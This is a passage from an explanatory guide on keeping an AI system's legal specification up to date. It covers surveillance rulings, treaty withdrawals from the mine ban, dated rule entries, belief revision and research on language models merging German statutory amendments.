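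The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid and sent that question back to the Fourth Circuit. Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote that the later stages of the search were not specific enough, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Their view is not binding, but software that summarizes the whole document could easily record it as a holding of the Court, so a lawyer should check which opinion each proposed rule comes from.

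Since July 2025 Google has stored these location records on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them. Other apps still collect location data. The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, quoted in Jacobs's *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant*, thinks the decision could support arguments for requiring warrants for other mass surveillance, such as camera networks. A specification should not treat this prediction as current law.

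A ruling can also stop applying soon after a court issues it, because a stay can suspend it while an appeal proceeds. If a trial judge strikes down a surveillance rule on Monday and an appeals court stays that decision on Thursday, the rule applies again from Thursday. The maintainer has to follow the case's docket, the court's list of filings and orders, until the appeals are over.

### Policies that a department can change alone

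Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons can be changed without approval from a legislature or court. The 2012 and 2023 versions have the same number, so a specification that cites only "Directive 3000.09" does not show which one its author used. The watch list should store a copy of each version with its effective date, so that the maintainer can compare their full texts.

A reviewer has to compare the definitions, the exemptions and the list of officials who can grant approval, as well as search the new version for familiar phrases. Both versions require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", so a search for those words would find no change even if the surrounding procedures or exceptions had changed.

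The presidential memorandum of June 2026 announced another update, due by 3 September. The maintainer should have checked the department's website that day and kept checking until the new version appeared. A missed deadline does not cancel the old directive. The entry also needs to cover the president's instructions to the department, because someone who watched only the department's website would have learned of the update when it was already in effect.

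The 2023 reversal in the Defense Department's Law of War Manual on whether to presume that a person is a civilian was harder to anticipate, because Congress had not passed a statute on the point and the United States had not joined a new treaty. If the watch list had given the rule's source only as "customary international law", the maintainer would have had no document to check. The entry should cite the manual for the department's reading and list the customary law separately, since the department can revise only its reading.

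Comparing the two versions of the manual would have found the new passage, but not how it affects an AI system that helps choose targets. Suppose the system labels people in drone footage as "fighter", "civilian" or "unknown", and an officer may attack only people labeled "fighter". The new presumption might change what the system shows the officer about an "unknown" person without changing the labels. A lawyer and an engineer have to work out the effect together. If the change also alters how the weapon behaves, the weapon may need a new legal review.

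### Sorting the changes

When a change is found through the watch list, someone has to decide whether it is editorial or substantive. An editorial change, such as a renumbered section or a renamed department, doesn't alter the rule's effect, so the maintainer only corrects the citation. A substantive change alters what the system may do, what it must do or when a rule applies, and it requires an update to the specification. If nobody can yet say what the change does, the maintainer should record it as uncertain.

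The size of an edit is a poor guide to its legal effect. If the department reissued a directive with "Department of War" in place of "Department of Defense", the new name might appear on every page without affecting a single rule. *S. 4465* altered little more than a date, and it kept a national surveillance programme's statute in force for six weeks. Software can find both edits, but it should not be allowed to classify an edit as editorial just because few words changed.

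Treating a substantive change as editorial is also more harmful than the reverse, because the system may apply the wrong rule for months before anyone notices. Treating an editorial change as substantive only wastes an hour of a lawyer's time. It therefore makes sense for reviewers to call a change editorial only when they can explain why it has no effect, and to send everything else to a lawyer.

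### What to do while the law is unsettled

*Chatrie* did not settle whether a government agency needs a warrant to search location records it buys from a data broker. Kagan wrote that police intrude on a protected interest "when they demand the information" from a company, and an agency that buys the records makes no such demand. Suppose an analyst at an agency without a warrant asks an AI system to trace a citizen's movements in purchased records. The maintainer of the system's legal specification could keep the old rule, adopt the stricter reading that requires a warrant, or refer the question to a lawyer.

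If a maintainer keeps the old rule, the system will continue to help with such requests. No court has forbidden the practice, and keeping the rule stops the maintainer from inventing law. But an AI system could help with thousands of searches before a court rules. If the court then rules against the agency, those searches will have been unlawful, and the people tracked cannot get their privacy back.

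Under the stricter reading, the system refuses unless the agency has a warrant. After *Carpenter*, a system that required a warrant for even two hours of phone location data would have been consistent with the Supreme Court's later ruling in *Chatrie*. It would also have refused requests that the Fourth Circuit panel considered lawful in 2024, when no one knew whether the Supreme Court would agree with the panel.

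The stricter reading of a legal change can be the riskier one where the law imposes a duty to act, because refusing can itself break the law. For example, a communications company might have read the repeal of Section 702 strictly and stopped all cooperation on 12 June. But the transition clause kept Section 702 directives binding, so the company would have risked contempt of court.

Referring the question to a lawyer makes a named person responsible for the answer, but it takes time and the answer may still be wrong. Fourteen appeals judges read the same briefs in Chatrie's case and split evenly. A lawyer who works for the agency may also prefer the reading that lets the agency continue what it is doing. The referral should therefore include the strongest argument against the agency's position, and the lawyer should record their reasons so that someone else can check them.

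The system also needs a temporary rule to follow while a referral is pending. For rules that protect people from surveillance or attack, the stricter reading is usually better, because a delayed search can often go ahead later, while an unlawful search or a mistaken strike cannot be undone. Where a strict reading might breach a duty, as with the directives under Section 702, the system should pass each affected request to a person until the lawyer answers. In both cases, the watch list should show the temporary rule, the lawyer responsible and a deadline. Otherwise the temporary rule can stay in the specification for years because nobody returned to it.

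## Recording treaty withdrawals and the duties that survive them

Estonia's parliament voted on 4 June 2025 to leave the mine ban treaty, but the treaty bound the country until 27 December. If a maintainer had copied "Estonia has left the mine ban treaty" from a news report into a legal specification before then, the entry would have been false. Even after that date, an AI system couldn't determine from the entry which rules on mines Estonia must still obey.

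The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near. Its members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, or help anyone else to do so. It does not ban mines designed to destroy vehicles. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving, each citing worsening security in the region.

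Lithuania had already left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans most weapons that scatter bomblets. No state had withdrawn from a humanitarian disarmament treaty before, according to Lex International's *Lithuania's withdrawal from the Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2024).

### From the vote to the effective date

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main treaty on how treaties work, allows a state to withdraw from a treaty in the way that treaty provides. Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention requires a departing state to notify the other members, the UN Security Council and the depositary, and to explain its reasons in full. The depositary, here the UN Secretary-General, keeps the treaty's official records. Withdrawal takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same waiting period.

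Estonia's president signed the withdrawal act into law on 13 June. Estonia (2025) then told the treaty's other members that its national procedure was complete and that formal notice would follow soon. The depositary received the notice on 27 June, which started the six-month period. The UN circulated the notice on 3 July.

The UN's depositary notices give the dates for all six withdrawals: *Estonia* (2025), *Latvia* (2025), *Lithuania* (2025), *Finland* (2025), *Poland* (2025) and, for cluster munitions, *Lithuania* (2024).

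| State | Treaty | Notice to the depositary | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Ottawa | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Ottawa | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Ottawa | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

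Many documents use "withdrew" for one of the earlier steps. Poland's act of withdrawal, which the United Nations (2025) circulated to the Security Council, is dated 5 August 2025 and states that Poland "has withdrawn", more than six months before its withdrawal took effect. In September 2025, Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) also stated that the five states had withdrawn, although the treaty still bound all of them. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) listed all five among the states parties taking part in the members' meeting in Geneva that December.

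Official records can be wrong too. One version of the UN's registration record for Lithuania's first withdrawal, *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2025), dates the notice 6 September 2025, six months after the withdrawal took effect. Another version gives the correct year, 2024. Software that copied the first version would have stored the wrong date, but a simple check that the notice comes before the effective date could catch the error.

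The watch list should therefore store the vote, the withdrawal notice and the effective date separately, and take the last two from the depositary's notice. Anyone can subscribe to depositary notices by email, as a standard note in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2015) explains. A parliamentary vote is a useful early warning, but it should not change what the system does. On 18 July 2024, Lithuania's parliament voted to leave the cluster munitions treaty, and the government sent the withdrawal notice seven weeks later.

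Each treaty also needs its own entry. From 6 March to 26 December 2025, Lithuania was still bound by the Ottawa Convention but no longer by the cluster munitions treaty. The Ottawa Convention covers anti-personnel mines, which the cluster munitions treaty excludes. During those months, Lithuania could therefore acquire a shell that scattered bomblets without breaching either treaty, but not one that scattered anti-personnel mines. A single rule on "cluster munitions and mines" would have been wrong about one of the two weapons.

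### If the state is at war when the six months end

In its notices, the UN says only that each withdrawal "would take effect" on the date given, because Article 20 delays a withdrawal if the departing state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end. The withdrawal then takes effect when the conflict ends. Had Russia attacked Estonia in November 2025 and the fighting continued past 27 December, the ban would have bound Estonia for the rest of the war. An attack in January 2026 would not have delayed the withdrawal, because it would already have taken effect.

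Article 68 of the Vienna Convention also lets a state revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the notice takes effect. The maintainer can prepare an update during the waiting period, but the system should not switch rules automatically when the date arrives. Someone first has to confirm that the state has not revoked its notice and is not in an armed conflict. Checking for a conflict may need a lawyer, because the armed-conflict clause doesn't mention the conflict's size or place, and a state with troops fighting abroad might fall under it. MAG, a mine-clearance charity, confirmed on 27 December 2025 that the treaty no longer bound the Baltic states.

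Withdrawal from the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and civilians, takes effect one year after notice, a longer wait than under the Ottawa Convention (Articles 63, 62, 142 and 158 of the First to Fourth Conventions respectively). If the state is in a conflict when it gives notice, it remains bound until peace has been concluded and protected people have been released and returned. The Ottawa Convention's test depends instead on whether the state is in a conflict when the waiting period ends, so a maintainer can't reuse one treaty's logic for the other.

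### Ukraine's disputed suspension

On 29 June 2025, President Zelenskyy signed a decree on Ukraine's withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention, according to RBC-Ukraine (2025). Because Ukraine was already at war with Russia, Article 20 would have prevented a withdrawal from taking effect until the war ended. On 18 July, Ukraine instead told the UN that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty from 17 July. The UN circulated this as *Ukraine* (2025) under the heading "communication". The depositary gave effective dates for the five notices of withdrawal but not for this communication.

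The Ottawa Convention does not mention suspension. Ukraine invoked Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which sometimes allows a state to leave or suspend a treaty after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. According to Human Rights Watch, a draft Ukrainian law argued that when Ukraine joined the mine ban, it relied on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. On this argument, Russia's full-scale invasion removed an essential basis of Ukraine's consent.

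Human Rights Watch answers that the treaty forbids the use of mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Ukraine may not have expected this war, but it accepted a treaty written to apply in wartime. Responsible Statecraft's *What use is a mine ban treaty* adds that the negotiators in 1997 rejected a proposal to allow suspension in conflicts with states outside the treaty. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* explains that Ukraine also cannot point to Russia's heavy use of mines as a breach, because Russia never joined the treaty.

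Human Rights Watch also relies on Article 73 of the Vienna Convention, which leaves aside questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities between states. According to a legal commentary in the Legal Tools database, the convention's drafters chose not to deal with the effect of war on treaties, and the diplomatic conference added Article 73 to keep the question open. Article 73 therefore weakens Ukraine's reliance on Article 62 but does not itself forbid suspension. The armed-conflict clause in the Ottawa Convention is better evidence against suspension, since that clause would achieve very little if a state at war could suspend the treaty.

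Article 65 of the Vienna Convention normally gives other parties at least three months to object to such a step. If one objects, the states must seek a peaceful settlement. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* names Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the states that filed formal objections. Responsible Statecraft's list also includes Australia, France, Ireland and the United Kingdom, but it mixes formal objections with other communications, so a maintainer would need the depositary's records for an exact list. In a letter of 29 July 2025, the UN left the dispute to the treaty's members without ruling on it.

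At their December meeting, the members agreed that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation", as Norwegian People's Aid reports. In their final report, they also named Ukraine as a member that has not met its duty to destroy its stockpiled mines. The legal case for suspension is weak, and the members' agreed reading is strong evidence that the treaty still binds Ukraine. Responsible Statecraft goes slightly too far in concluding that the meeting invalidated the suspension, because the meeting was not a court and Ukraine is not on the report's list of participating states.

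A yes-or-no field for "party to the treaty" can't properly record Ukraine's status. The entry should show that Ukraine remains a party, that its government has claimed a suspension since 17 July 2025, and that the other members reject the claim. Until the dispute ends, a system should follow the stricter reading and keep the ban in place. If the Ukrainian government ordered the maintainer of its own system to lift the ban, the maintainer should record the order as the government's position, not as a completed withdrawal.

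### What a state still owes after leaving

Leaving a treaty ends only the duties that come from that treaty alone. Article 43 of the Vienna Convention preserves any duty in the treaty that the state also has under other international law. Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention applies the same rule to states that withdraw from it.

Customary international law binds a state whether or not it belongs to a treaty. The principle of distinction allows forces to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Forces must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians. These rules restrict anti-personnel mines but don't ban them completely. The International Committee of the Red Cross's study of customary law lists duties for forces that use mines: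 to take particular care to limit indiscriminate effects, to record the mines' locations as far as possible, and to remove them or make them harmless after the fighting.

Other treaties may impose more specific duties. Lithuania's notice of withdrawal from the Ottawa Convention lists several that still bind it, including the Geneva Conventions, the Arms Trade Treaty, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, and the amended mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The mines protocol is the most relevant here because it regulates anti-personnel mines without banning them altogether. For example, it forbids mines that common metal detectors can't find, and it requires forces to fence, mark and guard areas containing mines that do not destroy themselves. A maintainer who deleted every rule on anti-personnel mines after the withdrawal would delete these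 requirements too.

In its notice, Estonia mentions the Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocols but not the mines protocol, which also binds Estonia. A maintainer can start the list of surviving duties from a government's withdrawal letter, but then has to check the list against the depositaries' records of which treaties the state belongs to.

Withdrawal doesn't excuse earlier violations either. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, it ends the duty to perform the treaty from the effective date but doesn't change the legal consequences of what happened before then. Ukraine has been investigating reports that its forces fired anti-personnel mines in and around Izium in 2022. Even if Ukraine lawfully left the treaty banning these mines after the war, an investigator would still have to judge those acts under the ban.

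Domestic law can also keep the ban in force after the treaty stops binding the state. Article 9 of the Ottawa Convention requires members to back its prohibitions with legal measures, including criminal penalties. A state that did this by statute has to amend or repeal that statute separately, unless it was written to end with the treaty. Until then, a soldier who laid a mine could be committing a crime under domestic law without violating the treaty. Military orders may also stay in place after withdrawal. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs explains in *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* that withdrawal allows the government to start planning the return of anti-personnel mines through the defence administration's usual process, so Finnish commanders did not automatically gain permission to use them on the effective date.

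### The mine entry for an Estonian planner

Suppose Estonian staff officers use an AI planning assistant that drafts defence plans, compares equipment and prepares orders. The table shows what its entry on anti-personnel mines should allow.

| Period | The assistant may help with | The assistant must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Day before notice (26 June 2025) | Mine clearance, permitted detection training, lawful use of anti-vehicle mines, questions about the planned withdrawal | Plans to use, buy, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines |
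| Waiting period (27 June to 26 December 2025) | The same, plus drafting the legal guidance and safety training that will apply later | The same |
| From 27 December 2025 | Planning, buying and storing anti-personnel mines, if Estonian law and orders allow it | Any plan that breaks a surviving rule |

By 26 June, Finland's parliament and president had approved the withdrawal, and an officer might reasonably have believed that the ban was over. If the officer had asked for a plan to lay anti-personnel mines along a road near the Russian border, the assistant should have refused and offered a plan that used lawful obstacles instead. It could still have helped with a course on finding mines, because the treaty lets members keep the minimum number of mines needed for training in detection, clearance and destruction. Finland reported keeping 15,851 for this purpose as of 2021, according to the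 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Finland*.

The notice of 27 June changed almost nothing about what the assistant could do. If an officer had asked in October for a purchase order for mines to arrive in February 2026, the assistant should have refused, even though delivery would have come after the effective date. The treaty also forbids encouraging anyone to do what it bans, and the order could have encouraged a manufacturer to start producing the mines while the treaty still bound Estonia. A request for a study of where mines might be useful in 2026 is less clear. The study would involve no mines, but it would prepare for their use, so the assistant should have sent the request to a lawyer.

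On 27 December the maintainer had to confirm that Estonia had not revoked its withdrawal notice, that it was not in an armed conflict, and that no domestic law or order still imposed the ban. If so, the assistant could help plan a minefield. The plan should show the exact position of the mines, the fences and warning signs, the soldiers who will guard the area, and how the army will clear it after the fighting. Allies that remain in the Ottawa Convention may have to stay out of parts of this work.

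In every period, the assistant must refuse to plan mines aimed at civilians, such as a belt of mines around a village to stop its residents from returning. It must also refuse to plan a minefield that, as the army intends to use it, would strike civilians and soldiers indiscriminately, or one whose expected harm to civilians is excessive. No treaty withdrawal lifts these limits, because they are also customary law. The detailed rules on detectable mines and fencing apply for as long as Estonia belongs to the mines protocol, so the entry should list them separately and name the protocol as their source.

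The old rule also has to stay on file, because the Ottawa ban still applies to a mine laid in November 2025, even if a military lawyer first asks the assistant about the mine in 2027.

### Reservations and the International Criminal Court

A reservation is a statement, made when a state joins a treaty, that excludes or changes the effect of some provisions for that state. Some reservations mainly affect who can enforce a rule. The United States, for example, joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation requiring its specific consent before the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute against it under that treaty. This limits the court's power, but the United States still has a duty not to commit genocide. Other reservations change what a state must do, so the maintainer has to read each one. The entry should also record objections from other members, because a reservation can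 apply in relations with one state and not with another.

Leaving the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, also changes how the law is enforced more than what conduct it prohibits. Under Article 127 of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, a withdrawal normally takes effect one year after notice and does not cancel duties that arose earlier. The Philippines left in March 2019, but six years later its police arrested former president Rodrigo Duterte on a warrant from the court for crimes allegedly committed while the country was still a member.

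A state's withdrawal from the court should leave a planning assistant's ban on attacking civilians unchanged, because the Geneva Conventions and customary law also contain that ban. The entries on arresting suspects, handing over evidence and cooperating with the court's investigators may need new wording, but they may still have to keep the old rule for cases that began before the withdrawal took effect.

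## Writing rules with dates, versions and a change history

The Estonian mine entry has different answers for different periods, so its reader has to know which period an act falls into. Many written rules omit the periods they apply to. A maintainer in late 2017 might have put "Police no longer need a judge's order for blood samples" into a specification for German police. That would have been roughly right for drunk drivers, but the sentence leaves out when the change took effect, which cases it covers and what the rule was before.

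Courts can also apply outdated versions of a rule. In October 2019, a German administrative court banned evening and Sunday afternoon matches at a new football stadium in Freiburg. It relied on noise limits that a revised regulation had replaced two years earlier with limits five decibels higher (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025, *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes*).

### The fields of an entry

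Each rule needs its own entry, detailed enough for a lawyer who has never seen the rule to decide whether it governs a particular act. The table shows a completed entry for a change to section 81a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure, which covers physical examinations of suspects. From 24 August 2017, the change allowed police to order blood samples for certain traffic offences without a judge's approval.

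| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule text | For orders given on or after 24 August 2017, a prosecutor, or a police officer acting as the prosecutor's investigator, may order a blood sample without a judge if specific facts support a suspicion of drunk or drugged driving (section 316 of the Criminal Code) or of certain related offences in sections 315a and 315c |
| Source and pinpoint | Code of Criminal Procedure, section 81a, paragraph 2, sentence 2; amending act in the Federal Law Gazette 2017, part I, page 3202 |
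| Jurisdiction | Germany, federal criminal procedure |
| Date adopted | 17 August 2017 (date of the amending act) |
| Date in force | 24 August 2017 |
| Date of expiry | None |
| Acts covered | Orders for blood samples given on or after 24 August 2017; the date of the trial doesn't matter |
| What it replaces | Nothing; it adds an exception to sentence 1, which otherwise still requires a judge unless delay would endanger the investigation |
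| Interpretation relied on | New procedural rules govern procedural steps taken after they come into force; the entry covers whether the order was lawful, not whether a court may use the result as evidence |
| Approver | Name of the responsible lawyer, the date of approval and the date the entry went into the system |
| Linked tests | The two traffic stops described below; one order on 23 August 2017 and one on 24 August; a blood sample in an assault case |

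The field for what a rule replaces is easy to get wrong. The 2017 act left the judge rule in place and made an exception to it, which lawyers call a derogation. If the maintainer had marked the judge rule as superseded, the system could have told an officer investigating an assault that no judge was needed. The judge rule therefore keeps its own entry, with no end date and a link to the exception. Leaving out a real replacement does damage as well, because AI programs that check citations can then pass a replaced document as current, as Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) found in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*

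### Two blood samples

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests whether language models apply the right version of German statutes. In its section 81a case, an officer stops a driver who smells strongly of alcohol and slurs his speech on 3 March 2017. A judge is on duty, but the officer orders a blood sample without asking, because he believes he can decide for himself in traffic cases.

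The date of the order determines which entry applies. The exception covers only orders made on or after 24 August 2017, so the judge rule applies to this earlier one. Because a judge was available, the officer could have asked for an order without endangering the investigation, so he acted unlawfully. If he had made the same stop in March 2018, the exception would have made his order lawful. A court hearing the 2017 case in March 2018 would still have to find the 2017 order unlawful.

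If the rule text includes the date, a model can make this comparison even when it receives that text without the other fields. Even so, models sometimes choose a newer version when an older one applies to the facts.

The sample answer that Prior and colleagues print for this case places the judge rule in paragraph 1 of section 81a, but the rule is in the first sentence of paragraph 2, just before the exception. The answer still reaches the right result, but software that used its citation to look for later amendments would have monitored the wrong paragraph.

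### When a rule is in force, takes effect and applies

The table separates the date in force from the acts covered because a legal rule can start in more than one sense. The standards body OASIS publishes LegalRuleML, a format for writing legal rules so that software can process them. The *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* distinguishes a rule's entry into force from its efficacy (when it begins to produce its legal effect) and its applicability (when it applies).

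Suppose a statute limiting how long an agency may keep phone records comes into force on 1 July. It gives the agency until 1 October to start deleting, and it applies to records collected since 1 January. A specification that stored only "1 July" could make an AI system delete records three months early. It could also make the system keep records from the spring because they were collected before the statute came into force. The entry for Section 702 needs separate dates for the same reason, since its rules continue to apply after its repeal.

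*Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax statute that is in force in October but applies only to taxable events from the following January. In criminal law, however, a more lenient law may apply to acts committed before its enactment. German courts compare the law at the time of the offence with the law at sentencing and apply the milder one. This principle concerns punishment, so it doesn't affect who may order a blood sample under section 81a. The "interpretation relied on" field should include this limit.

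LegalRuleML can record a rule's jurisdiction, the authority behind it and competing interpretations of the same text. It can also link one rule to several provisions, or several rules to one provision, which helps a maintainer find every entry that an amendment might affect. Storing a rule's dates in a standard format makes them searchable, but a lawyer still has to work them out from the statute and its transitional clauses.

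### Repeal for the future and annulment from the start

An end date is ambiguous unless the entry records how the rule ended. *Changing Legal Systems* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2010) models the difference between abrogation, which normally removes a rule for the future, and annulment, which removes it from the start. Suppose a statute lets analysts search intercepted messages without a warrant, and an analyst runs a search in 2026. If the legislature repeals the statute for the future in 2027, the search remains lawful. If a court annuls the statute instead, the search had no legal basis even when she ran it.

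Some changes fall between these two. In an earlier paper, Governatori and Rotolo imagine a 2006 rule that classes anyone earning less than 5,000 euros a year as needy, and another that gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature removes the first rule, lowers the limit to 3,000 euros and offers needy people medical aid.

Someone who earns 4,000 euros loses the legal basis for her housing if the first rule is annulled. If it is only abrogated, jurists could argue that she keeps the housing but can't claim medical aid, because her old status doesn't carry over into 2007. The entry for the removed rule should therefore list which of its past effects survive. The trial court in Chatrie's case made a similar distinction when it found the geofence warrant unconstitutional but still admitted the evidence.

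Annulment also means that the question "What was the law in 2026?" can have two correct answers. A lawyer in 2026 would have said the statute allowed the search, while a lawyer in 2028 would say the search never had a valid basis. Governatori and Rotolo represent this with two timelines, one for successive versions of the whole legal system and one for the dates inside each version. An annulment in 2027 changes how the 2027 version treats the year 2026 but leaves the 2026 version unchanged.

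Governatori and Rotolo illustrate the timelines with an invented tax law. From 1 January, people whose income for the previous year exceeds $100,000 pay a top rate of 50%. On 15 February the legislature changes the rate to 30%. An employee who files her return on 20 January has a top rate of 50%, but if she files after 15 February, her top rate is 30% on the same income. To give the correct rate, a system must identify both the version of the law to use and the tax year in question.

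Nobody should therefore overwrite an entry in an AI legal specification. When a court annuls a rule, the maintainer should add a new version of the entry, with the date it was recorded, and keep the old one. An investigator can then determine whether the 2026 search was lawful and, separately, whether the AI system followed the specification it had on the day of the search. A signed log of changes could help show that nobody had altered the old version since.

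### Removing one rule out of three

Even with every date settled, a repeal can leave doubt about which rules remain. Suppose a specification for an intelligence agency contains these rules:

1. Analysts may search any records that the agency lawfully holds.
2. The agency lawfully holds the location records it has bought.
3. Analysts may search location records that the agency has bought.

The legislature repeals rule 3 to stop these searches. Deleting the rule from the specification doesn't stop them, because rules 1 and 2 together still allow them. The maintainer also has to remove rule 1 or rule 2. If rule 1 goes, the agency keeps its location records but loses its general power to search everything else it holds. If rule 2 goes, the agency keeps that general power, but nothing in the specification makes it lawful to hold the location records.

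*On the Logic of Theory Change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) founded the modern theory of belief revision. It gave the standard mathematical account of how to add or remove statements from a set without giving up more than necessary. Alchourrón was a philosopher of law, and he and Makinson had earlier asked what remains of a legal code when an authority removes one norm. *Logics for Legal Dynamics* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2015) also credits legal change with inspiring the field.

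Let K be a set of statements that includes everything that follows from them, and let p be the statement to remove. A remainder is a subset of K that doesn't imply p but would imply it if anyone enlarged the subset with further statements from K. There are often several remainders, and the set of all of them is written K ⊥ p. A selection function γ picks the preferred ones, and the result keeps only what those have in common:

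K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

Applying the same idea to just the three written rules gives two remainders, rule 1 alone and rule 2 alone. The mathematics doesn't determine which is better. A cautious maintainer who refused to choose would keep only what the two share, which is nothing, so the agency would lose both rules because of one repeal.

A lawyer might well reject both remainders and rewrite rule 1 so that analysts may search any lawfully held records except bought location records. This stops the searches and changes as little else as possible. Another lawyer could argue that the legislature was only removing a redundant provision and that the permission survives. The entry has to record which reading the maintainer adopted and why, or two engineers could build different systems from the same repeal.

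Another difficulty, as Governatori and Rotolo point out, is that the standard theory removes conclusions, while legislatures and courts remove rules. Their example is abstract, but the same problem arises in surveillance law. Suppose one rule makes journalists' messages privileged, a second requires a judge's approval to search privileged messages, and a third requires a judge's approval to search journalists' messages. A court then annuls the first rule. A program that removes the conclusion "privileged" and everything that follows from it will also remove the requirement for a judge's approval, even though the third rule still imposes it.

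They try blocking only the annulled rule, which leaves the third rule working. This handles the example, but they conclude that such methods handle retroactive changes poorly, so they turn to two timelines. Rotolo (2010) partly revises this view in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, arguing that under some restrictions, a method that changes the rules themselves can capture significant aspects of annulment, abrogation and derogation. Whatever method the software uses, the maintainer should test the system's conclusion as well as the deleted text, for example by asking whether a search of a journalist's messages still needs a judge.

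### Using a language model to merge amendments

Legislatures often publish an amendment as an instruction, such as "replace 3,000 with 5,000", so someone has to merge it into the old text before writing the entry. Germany's free official website of federal laws carries only current versions, and updates can be late. According to Prior and colleagues, on 30 July 2025 its consolidated text still lacked a telecommunications privacy law that had taken effect on 14 May 2024. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) explains that consolidated texts have no legal value in France, where only the original law and its amendments are authentic. The source field should therefore cite the amending act even if the maintainer worked from a consolidated copy.

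Prior and colleagues tested whether a language model could merge amendments into existing legal text. They gave GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the old text of a provision and the instruction amending it, then compared the result with the published consolidated version. Ignoring spacing, the model's text matched exactly for 50% of 908 amendments to four German codes. The rate ranged from 76% for the Criminal Code to 30% for the Income Tax Act.

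They also tested 117 chains, in which the model had to apply an average of nearly three amendments in order. Only 21% of the final texts matched. Mistakes spread along a chain because a later amendment may edit words that an earlier one inserted. In one simplified example, the first amendment adds a sentence making prosecution automatic for property damage above 10,000 euros, and the second extends that sentence to damage affecting public infrastructure. If the model fails to add that sentence, the second amendment has nothing to change.

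An inexact text may still be legally harmless. A legal expert reviewed 100 of the inexact texts and found that 27 had only cosmetic or minimal differences and 24 had limited technical ones. Of the rest, 36 changed the substance of the provision materially and 12 changed it in major ways, such as turning "may" into "must" or altering a penalty. If that sample is typical of the single amendments, roughly a quarter of all the texts the model produced from one amendment contained a substantive error. Most would have been easy to correct once someone had found them.

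Automatic similarity scores did not reveal these errors. The model's texts averaged between 93% and 99% for similarity of meaning, because changing one word in a long provision barely affects the score. A maintainer who accepted every text scoring above 95% could have loaded a rule that forbids what the statute allows.

These figures probably understate what current software can do. GPT-4.1-mini was not a leading model even in 2025, and some errors came from extracting amendments from multi-column PDFs. Prior and colleagues cite a Japanese program from 2008 that worked on structured files and reached 99.47% accuracy with sixteen search patterns, so better files may help as much as a better model. But the German experiment left out retroactive amendments because the reference texts did not reflect them, so it did not test the changes whose dates are hardest to handle.

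Software can still save time by drafting the merged text, as long as a lawyer checks each change against the amending act. The French project makes this check easier by turning every amending text into a short program that performs the edits. A reviewer can inspect an instruction such as "delete the second sentence of article 4" instead of searching a whole statute for differences.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

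AI companies already keep histories of their behaviour documents. OpenAI has published dated versions of its Model Spec since May 2024 and now keeps the text in a public repository, where anyone can compare versions. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023, largely a list of principles, and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer document that gives the reasoning behind them. Its announcement explained why the company had changed its approach. That explanation helps readers understand the new document, but OpenAI's repository is more useful for finding out which sentence changed and when.

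Neither kind of history would show a change in the law. OpenAI's general requirement to comply with applicable laws doesn't cite a specific statute, so a repeal doesn't by itself produce a new version or change note. The date on the document shows only when OpenAI changed its own text, not which country's law the company had checked or which reading of an unsettled ruling its lawyers had adopted.

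That is reasonable for a document covering ordinary users in many countries, because a list of every relevant statute would be enormous and soon out of date. It is not enough for an intelligence agency. Anthropic also wrote its constitution for its general-access models, so the document may not fully describe a model trained for a specialized government customer. The agency needs dated entries for the rules that limit its own work, and each release of its system should come with a note listing the entries that changed and the date a lawyer last checked the rest.

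## Getting a legal change into a deployed model

Even after a maintainer writes a correct entry for a new warrant rule, the deployed model will answer from what it learned in training until someone adds the entry to the running system. In the meantime, it may apply a law that a later one has replaced. Researchers have measured this error and the opposite one, in which a model applies the newest law to conduct that an older law governs.

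### Law that changed after training

In *Asking For An Old Friend*, the source of the section 81a example, Prior and colleagues tested five models on 312 questions about German statutes. For 115 of the questions, the answer depended on an amendment that took effect after the models' knowledge cutoff. One was about a tenant who objected to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Before 1 January 2025, the tenant had to object in writing and sign by hand, but since then an email has been enough.

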